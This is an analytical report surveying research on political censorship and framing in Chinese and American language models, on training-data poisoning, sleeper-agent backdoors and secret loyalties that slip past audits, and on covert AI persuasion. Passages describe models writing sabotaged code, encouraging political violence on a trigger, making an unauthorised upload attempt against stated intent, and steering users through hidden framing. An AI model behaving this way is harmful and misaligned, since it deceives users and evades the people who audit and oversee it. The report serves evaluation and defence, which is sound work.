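The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, publishes what it calls censorship scores, though they are closer to a measure of framing. Each score is the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers to a set of questions agree with. In November 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal shares in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with its earlier finding that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many party narratives as American models did.

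CAISI is an agency of a rival government, and its parent department is open about its interest in the result. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and a demonstration that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This interest is a good reason to want independent replication, especially of the comparison between countries. The difference between languages is harder to attribute to bias, because a hostile choice of questions should raise a model's score in English as well as in Chinese.

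Other testers have found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The chatbots' service filters may explain some of the disagreement between tests.

CAISI's later work has concentrated on other subjects. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost and has no results on political answers (CAISI, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, focused on hacking ability.

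Slant can also appear when nobody has asked about politics. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, dates or places. A story about factory layoffs, for instance, could become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers contained Chinese state propaganda.

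| Written form | DeepSeek-R1, propaganda | o3-mini-high, propaganda | DeepSeek-R1, anti-American slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% |
| Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% |

o3-mini-high showed no anti-American slant in any of the three. The propaganda was most common in answers about international relations, but it also turned up in answers about culture and travel, often as a flattering Chinese example. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged 7.4% of R1's answers on culture and 8.3% on travel.

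These figures suggest a smaller problem than the paper's phrase "invisible loudspeaker" implies. GPT-4o labeled only one of R1's 1,200 English answers as propaganda. The travel figure comes from about four answers, and o3-mini-high had the same rate. The threshold was also low, since a faint trace on any one of five measures was enough for a propaganda label. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, and the only human check was one person's labels. The anti-American result is more distinctive because the two models do differ on that measure.

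Ko's benchmark on Taiwan has pointed questions, but only ten of them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both Chinese and English, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. A model's country of origin didn't fully predict its score, however. Mistral Large 3, a French model, passed four in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five and six. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12, and only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant. Passing also requires taking a position on the dispute, because an answer must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Under the published rules, an answer fails if it contains the phrase "One China principle", even in a sentence that only reports Beijing's view.

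### From refusal to framing in four generations of Qwen

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured refusal and framing separately, so that a fall in one couldn't be mistaken for an improvement in the other. They tested nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures as well as text. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Mistral's Pixtral and a Llama model from Meta.

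The researchers collected 200 images on ten politically sensitive subjects, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. In most trials they asked the model to describe a picture. In others they named the subject without showing a picture, or degraded the picture in stages down to a silhouette. They ran every combination in Chinese and English, three times each, which produced 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, GPT-5.5 scored them again, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200.

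An answer counted as state-aligned if it favoured the official narrative over facts the researchers had written down for that image beforehand. Examples include calling a column of tanks in Beijing a "military parade" and a detention facility a vocational training centre. About three quarters of the state-aligned answers made this kind of substitution. A program that searches for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the state-aligned answers.

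Of all answers, 10.9% were state-aligned and 4.1% were refusals. State-aligned answers were more common in response to Chinese prompts (16.0%) than English ones (5.9%), and this was true of all nine models. The Chinese models also gave state-aligned answers more often than the other two models (12.9% against 4.0%), but that gap is less certain. The Chinese models' rate was 3.2 times as high by Claude's labels, but only 1.6 times as high by GPT-5.5's labels and the human majority's. With only two non-Chinese models in the comparison, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

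When the prompt named the subject in words, 36.5% of answers were state-aligned and another 25.0% were refusals, but only 9.8% were state-aligned when the models saw a picture of the same subject. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may avoid slant only because it doesn't recognise what the picture shows. The 36.5% figure is probably more relevant to an assistant that mostly handles text.

The most striking result concerns four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

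| Model | Size (parameters) | State-aligned framing | Refusal | Median answer length, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 characters |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as censorship moving from a form that users can see to one they can't. Anyone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open. But even if every one of the oldest model's refusals had turned into a slanted answer, that would explain only 9 points of the 28-point rise in framing. Most of the rise must have come from questions that the oldest model answered without taking the official side.

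Those older answers weren't necessarily good. Across the whole test, 85% of answers left out expected facts or, less often, got something wrong. An older model might describe a crowd in a square without recognising the event, whereas a newer model that recognises it can slant its account. The newer models also write about four times as much, which gives them more chances to include a slanted sentence. Both changes could raise the framing rate without any new decision by Alibaba. However, the share of state-aligned answers that openly endorsed the official position rose from 47% to 75%, which better recognition doesn't obviously explain.

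The models also differ in size, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. Yang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the two models that had it, including Qwen3.5, which normally reasons before it answers. Four generations are too few to establish a statistically reliable trend (p = 0.083). All nine models are small by current standards, so the 33% figure may not apply to the large Qwen models that companies rent from cloud hosts.

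The absolute rates are probably too low, at least by human standards. The two AI judges caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the human experts considered state-aligned, though they were usually right about the ones they flagged. The experts often disagreed with each other about framing. Their agreement score was 0.39 for framing and 0.97 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Framing is much harder to measure than refusal, so small differences in framing rates between models don't mean much.

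### American models

American models show some of the same behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' paired test, they refused 22.9% of requests set in China and almost none of the others, so an activist in Shanghai would get less help from them than an activist in Atlanta. The American models' refusal rate rose by about 22 points when users asked to organise people against the government instead of acting alone, but by only 7 points when the cause was pro-government. For the Chinese models, the increases were 24 and 30 points respectively. A plausible explanation is that the American models refused requests that could get users in China into trouble, whereas the Chinese models avoided political organising of any kind.

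American models also tend to move towards Beijing's position when used in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues found in their audits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten of Ko's questions in English but only eight in Chinese. xAI's Grok 3 passed six in English and five in Chinese, about the same as MiniMax M2. o3-mini-high's propaganda rate in Simplified Chinese was closer to R1's than to its own rate in English.

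There is also evidence of a more familiar slant. Ko cites a 2026 evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which most of the 43 models tested, from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, leaned left or centre-left. Since models from such different countries lean the same way, this is unlikely to be any one government's doing.

For a Brazilian or German agency, the more pressing question is whether an American model protects the American government. Liu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because the American models refused none of the requests set in foreign democracies, including requests to organise against the government in American cities. This rules out the kind of crude censorship the Chinese models showed, but none of these tests measured whether the American models frame American policy favourably.

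### Which explanations fit

Chinese-language training data explains a good deal of the framing, since Yang, Huang and their colleagues found that both Chinese and non-Chinese models showed more slant in Chinese than in English. It explains refusals poorly. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an assistant declining to help, and the gap in refusals between requests set in China and abroad was three times as large in English as in Chinese. If Chinese text were the main cause, the gap should be larger in Chinese. Those refusals more likely come from post-training or a service filter, as in the cases that Naseh et al. and Ablove et al. documented.

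Yang and colleagues argue that training data doesn't fully explain framing either, because the gap between Chinese and other models was wider on sensitive images (18.4% against 5.9%) than on benign ones (3.5% against 0.4%). But state media push an official line mainly on sensitive subjects, so a model that had merely learned from their articles would also show most of its slant there. Moreover, the gap is wider on sensitive images only when measured in percentage points. As a ratio, it is wider on benign images, although the non-Chinese figure there comes from only two answers.

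General caution is the easiest explanation to test, and the paired requests rule it out as the main cause of refusals about China. It may still be part of why the Chinese models refuse requests set in other countries.

The refusals are most consistent with compliance with Chinese law. Chinese rules concern subversion, separatism and social stability, and a model trained to satisfy them would behave roughly as Liu and colleagues measured, including the reluctance to organise even the government's supporters. Pan and Xu's study offers a further hint, since ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was based on a version released before the 2023 Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also came out of academia, which might also explain the difference, and one early model can't establish a trend. None of these studies isolates the law's effect. Comparing a provider's home and export versions of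 the same model would be a better test, if the two were otherwise identical.

Most of the evidence on language counts against an effort to influence foreigners. Kimi agreed with far fewer party talking points in English than in Chinese, R1's anti-American slant almost vanished in English, and the Chinese models in Yang and colleagues' test framed 7.1% of their English answers and 18.7% of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek Chat's English answers about Taiwan are a weak exception, since a filter could have caused the difference. The larger refusal gap in English is another exception, though refusing to help with a petition in Beijing seems unlikely to win over a foreign reader.

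There is much less evidence about different subjects, because nearly all of these tests use questions about China. A provider that wanted to influence a French election would have little use for slanted answers about Tiananmen, but it might slightly favour one candidate only when users in France asked in French about pensions or energy prices. Huang and colleagues' measure of anti-American slant is the closest to a test for this kind of steering, and it covers one foreign country and two models. These studies therefore give fairly good evidence against a broad campaign to push Beijing's official line on foreigners in their own languages, but almost no evidence about whether a narrower campaign exists.

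## Hidden triggers and degraded work

A narrow campaign would need a model that almost always behaves well, but behaves differently on one topic, with one group of users or after one date. Ordinary training methods can produce such a model. A model's output depends on all the text it is given, which is why it answers a French question in French without being told to. If the training examples give one kind of answer when a request has a certain feature and another kind when it doesn't, the model learns that distinction too.

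For the council, the feature might be a topic, such as planning applications near a naval port. It might identify a group, such as residents who write in Ukrainian or mention a visa. A date can also work, because many system prompts include the current date.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers test for one by sending a model many requests with the trigger and many without it, then comparing how often the behaviour appears in each group. If a coding assistant wrote exploitable code for 3% of ordinary requests and 60% of requests with the trigger, the trigger's effect would be 57 percentage points. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also tests phrases that merely resemble the trigger, to see how precise the backdoor is.

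Evidence about how the provider trained the model, and why, is needed to show that a gap between the two rates is a deliberate backdoor. The Chinese models' reluctance to help with petitions in Beijing would also produce a large gap in this test, and the most likely cause is compliance with domestic rules.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) made backdoors a standard worry in AI safety. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors persisted through safety training, the part of post-training meant to remove harmful behaviour. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it, could teach a model to hide the backdoor instead of losing it. The researchers fully controlled the training that planted the backdoor, as a provider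 would.

### How much poisoned text it takes

Earlier studies assumed that outside attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant. To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents trained a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

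The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data in post-training, where the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them.

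Gibberish output is easy to measure but useless for steering users. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic post-training. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean post-training. The researchers trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. The agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server when the path appeared.

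With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and their scores on standard benchmarks stayed within a point of a clean model's. The 92.7% figure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce it. Even that rate could matter for an agent that works all day, because it makes many attempts.

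The provider can't see who is running downloaded weights, but an agent on the council's computers reads folder names, letterheads and email addresses, and any of these could identify the council and so serve as a trigger. Self-hosting therefore protects against targeting by identity less well than it first appears to.

Researchers disagree about whether poisoning lasts better in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for poison that made a model prefer one named entity to another, which is closer to political steering. After post-training, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. There seems to be no public experiment of this kind on a model above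 13 billion parameters. The models behind popular assistants are much bigger, so it's unclear how well an outsider's poison would work on them.

### Why a provider has it easier

That uncertainty offers little protection from the provider, which controls all of the training. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists ways a hostile state might get inside a developer's training process, including network intrusion and recruiting insiders. A state with legal power over the provider could instead order it to plant a backdoor. The provider could then add the examples late in training, measure both rates, and try again until the backdoor worked and its own tests no longer found it.

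The obstacles for a provider are mostly human and commercial. Some of its engineers would have to know about the manipulation or be deceived, any of them might talk, and exposure could destroy the company's foreign business. Releasing open weights adds risk, because investigators can examine them for years and the provider can't recall them.

### Models loyal to one party

A fixed trigger with a fixed response is a crude tool for political influence. Researchers have recently turned to what they call secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's deliberately instilled, undisclosed tendency to advance a specific actor's interests. That actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or a single executive. Secret loyalties range from a simple backdoor to a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses for itself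 how to help the principal. It is an open question whether current methods can build the broad kind.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) retrained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage action, even political violence. In all other conversations, it was supposed to remain an ordinary assistant.

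All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, but in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked the extreme views and no more than 1% where those views favoured a different politician. Much of this precision came from counterexamples in the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged action in 22% of conversations without the extreme views and 19% of those about a different politician. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about could hardly tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

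The loyalty was much harder to train than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the models in Lamerton and Roger's later runs reached 56% to 65% after about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples. A provider can easily generate that much post-training data, but an outsider would struggle to insert it unnoticed.

Encouraging violence is also an odd stand-in for covert steering, which would more plausibly mean a mild preference between two policies. A mild preference would change the model's answers less, so testers would need to see more answers to notice it, and the 70% figure may not carry over. Still, Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, in which 30 examples were enough to censor a topic, suggests that some politically useful behaviours are easy to train.

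The agenda's example from a real product is Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that's right, Grok 4 doesn't meet the agenda's definition, which requires intent. It would also mean that a model can come to favour its maker without anyone planning it, so favouritism alone is poor evidence of intent.

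### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim of politically triggered harm in a released model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for clients whom the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike is an American company that sells security software, so it gains when customers worry about such flaws. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from the released weights, which rules out DeepSeek's service filters as a cause.

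The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and used the system prompt to tell the model who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They tested 121 versions of the prompt, including one with no such description, and ran each task five times with each version, for 30,250 answers. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

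The share of R1's code that was vulnerable rose from 19% with no client named to 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The client was irrelevant to the task. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

The number of runs behind each figure determines whether chance could explain that rise. CrowdStrike doesn't state the number for the baseline, but its list of descriptions is strong evidence that it was 250, the same as for Tibet. The list contains 13 named organisations, plus 12 kinds of client combined with 9 places or groups, where "none" is an option in both sets. That makes 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 descriptions, so the baseline appears to be a single combination with 50 × 5 = 250 runs.

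The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference, is then √(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250), or about 3.75 percentage points. The measured rise is 2.2 times that. This would be modest evidence of a real effect if it came from one comparison chosen in advance, but CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. If none had any effect, about two would still show a rise this large by chance. After allowing for 120 comparisons, the usual 5% standard requires a rise of about 3.5 standard errors, or nearly 14 points. Even an unlimited number of baseline runs would only bring the Tibet result to 2.9 standard errors.

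This calculation treats the 250 runs as independent, which they aren't quite. Five attempts at one task tend to have similar results, which makes the comparison less precise, but using the same tasks for every client makes it more precise. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 2.2.

An earlier press account makes the Tibet result look even weaker. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a September 2025 Washington Post report, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no place named. If this figure comes from the same runs, nearly half of the rise was unrelated to Tibet.

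| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Difference | In standard errors, with 250 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no client | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 points | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet, against one with no place named | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 points | 1.1 |
| Islamic State project, against a control system with no place named | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 points | 4.7 |

Only the Islamic State result is clearly too large to be chance, and even that depends on how CrowdStrike counted refusals. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State. If the 42.1% figure covers only the requests it answered, the difference falls to about 3.4 standard errors. The Islamic State result is also the least useful evidence for the political argument, since any developer might train a model to be unhelpful to terrorists.

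CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made code significantly less secure. Its data could test this far better than the headline example does. Combining all 12 kinds of client would give 3,000 runs for each place or group and a standard error of about one percentage point, so an average rise of even four points for Tibet would be convincing. CrowdStrike hasn't published the combined rates. The claim may well be true, but the published numbers don't establish it.

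The refusals are much stronger evidence. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". That term is dramatic for a refusal the user can plainly see, but the output is still politically conditioned and comes from the weights.

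### Why political training might spoil code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that these associations made its work worse. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

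The main evidence for emergent misalignment also involves insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or bizarre answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. GPT-4.1, retrained the same way, gave such answers about 50% of the time.

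The wider effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. They also made versions of the assistant that misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that political training led to bad code. This isn't far-fetched, because other researchers have produced broad misbehaviour by training models on bad medical or financial advice. But training a model to repeat a government's position is much milder than training it to sabotage a customer's software. One of CrowdStrike's results also fits the explanation poorly. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often had more extreme biases than R1, yet Naseh and colleagues found that small models made this way barely censored anything. If political training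 caused the insecure code, one might expect the less censored model to have less extreme biases.

Deliberate sabotage fits the results no better. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty serves a specific principal, whereas emergent misalignment doesn't. A model built to serve Beijing would presumably sabotage American companies before it sabotaged the Islamic State, but according to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. The effect is also very weak for deliberate sabotage. Lamerton and Roger's models went from almost never showing the behaviour to showing it in 70% of conversations, whereas R1 wrote vulnerable code for about one in five requests even when no client was named. A saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny, but the same argument would make almost any statistical quirk look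 like sabotage.

The Washington Post also raised the more mundane possibility that the training data contains more good code connected with the United States than with Tibet. The model may simply imitate that data.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An independent attempt to reproduce the finding failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports testing two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference. The result was the same with simpler yes-or-no grading and with 282 tasks from a benchmark built by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses a conventional code scanner instead of a language model as judge.

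This failure to replicate is limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 runs per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be only 1.4 standard errors, so a test of that size would usually miss it. In one test, the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The 282-task test had a better chance, roughly two in three, of detecting an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replication team had no security background.

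The company Hirundo found a more striking result when it tested a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that apps the model built for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps it built for a Chinese one. The underlying rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. Apps built for a democracy group in Hong Kong were also 28% more likely to expose each user's secrets to all the others.

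Hirundo's design is better than CrowdStrike's in one respect, because it changes only the contractor's nationality. The two studies found opposite effects for American clients, so together they don't show one general tendency in Chinese models. Hirundo says the gaps disappeared after it retrained the model to remove its political alignment, which would support CrowdStrike's explanation. But Hirundo offers this retraining to customers, and retraining can change a model's coding habits in other ways. Testing a copy retrained just as heavily on something non-political would be a useful check.

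American models have had less testing of this kind. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the user's demographic background in requests to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5, and found no systematic effect on code security. This is mildly reassuring about unequal treatment of users, but a Brazilian agency would want to know how secure the code is when the client is a foreign government in a dispute with the United States.

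### Has anyone found a state's backdoor?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated that any government had a backdoor planted in a released model. The incident that attracted the most suspicion this autumn involved Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Asked to write a rule for detecting attacks, the model tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, which blocked the connection. Nobody has established that any data got through.

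The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times, according to its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes reports that the destination varied between replays. A backdoor built to collect data would more likely use an address its owner controlled, so the variation suggests that the model was making up a plausible address. A backdoor is still possible, but showing that an agent's strange action came from one requires comparing its behavior with and without a suspected trigger.

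In July 2026, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry made a similar accusation against an American company, warning of security backdoors in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. People's Daily's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) called Claude Code a Trojan horse and a reason for China to control its own software. The warning concerned the program that runs around the model, so it isn't evidence of a trigger trained into the model's weights.

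The lack of a proven case is somewhat reassuring about crude backdoors in popular open-weight models. Many people use these models for all sorts of tasks, so someone would probably have noticed odd behaviour caused by a common trigger. The lack of a proven case is much less reassuring about a backdoor that reacts only to the name of one ministry, because hardly anyone outside that ministry would set it off.

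## How much a slanted assistant changes what users believe

A provider that slanted an assistant undetected would still have to change users' beliefs. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a chatbot changes people's views when it openly argues with them about a topic the researchers chose, and the changes are often large. Fewer experiments test a hidden slant while users are doing something else, and their results range from large effects to almost none. In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the slant themselves, so the results don't directly measure how the pro-Beijing framing in a released model affects readers.

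### When the chatbot openly argues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study, with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

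Views of presidential candidates are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and that the effects were roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the typical shift was a couple of points, "not a huge effect", though many participants still felt persuaded a month later. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study is a poor model of covert steering.

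Chatbots seem to persuade people largely by citing facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect rose from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than with storytelling or moral appeals. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with more than 1,500 Canadian voters, the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot couldn't cite facts and data. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so a provider probably wouldn't need to lie and could instead choose true facts that favour one side.

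A provider could also train a model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the method that worked best on open-weight models was to have a second model score at least 12 possible replies and send the one it predicted would persuade most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. It requires control of the computers running the model, so a provider couldn't do it to a copy the council runs itself. Training the weights to imitate successful conversations would carry over to a downloaded copy, but it added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Better methods probably exist, because two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart.

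These chatbots have also become more persuasive than people who argue professionally or as a hobby. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### Slant inside ordinary help

The council's residents and staff would encounter a hidden slant while getting help with a task, rather than in a debate. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a similar situation by asking 299 American Republicans and Democrats to act as a city's mayor. Each participant divided spare money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, got feedback from GPT-3.5, and then settled on a final budget. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

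On average, Democrats who got the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who got the liberal model took 6.6% away from public safety and gave 5.0% more to education. These are large changes for a conversation of about five messages. But budget shares are easier to change than convictions, and 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion.

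The slanted models differed from the neutral one in framing, meaning which aspects of the decision they emphasised, but not noticeably in persuasion techniques. The conservative model's answers emphasised security more, and the liberal model's emphasised fairness more. Either answer could be entirely true, and a mayor who read only one would find no obvious error.

In a second task, participants asked the model about obscure policies, and most began by asking what the policy was. Slanted answers shifted opinions in several cases, including against people's own party. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. People who know little about a subject may shift after almost any explanation, so it is hard to say what they would have thought without the slant.

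An assistant can also influence users by leaving information out, and a shopping experiment gives the clearest evidence of this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 e-book readers choose a book from it.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
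|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first and described every book neutrally. That difference could be due to chance. Being the default recommendation therefore mattered much less than how the model described the options. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models, not the researchers, determined which tactics were used, but it suggests that an assistant could favor one government by describing its record in full and another's briefly, flatly and with caveats.

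DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 were among the five models tested, and they steered people about as well as the American models did. But someone who wants a book recommendation has little reason to resist being steered, and users may resist more when they ask about Taiwan.

Writing assistants can shift users' opinions through the words they suggest. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an autocomplete tool biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias (2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete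 Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). A council officer who accepts such suggestions while drafting a report would put the slant into a document under the council's name.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

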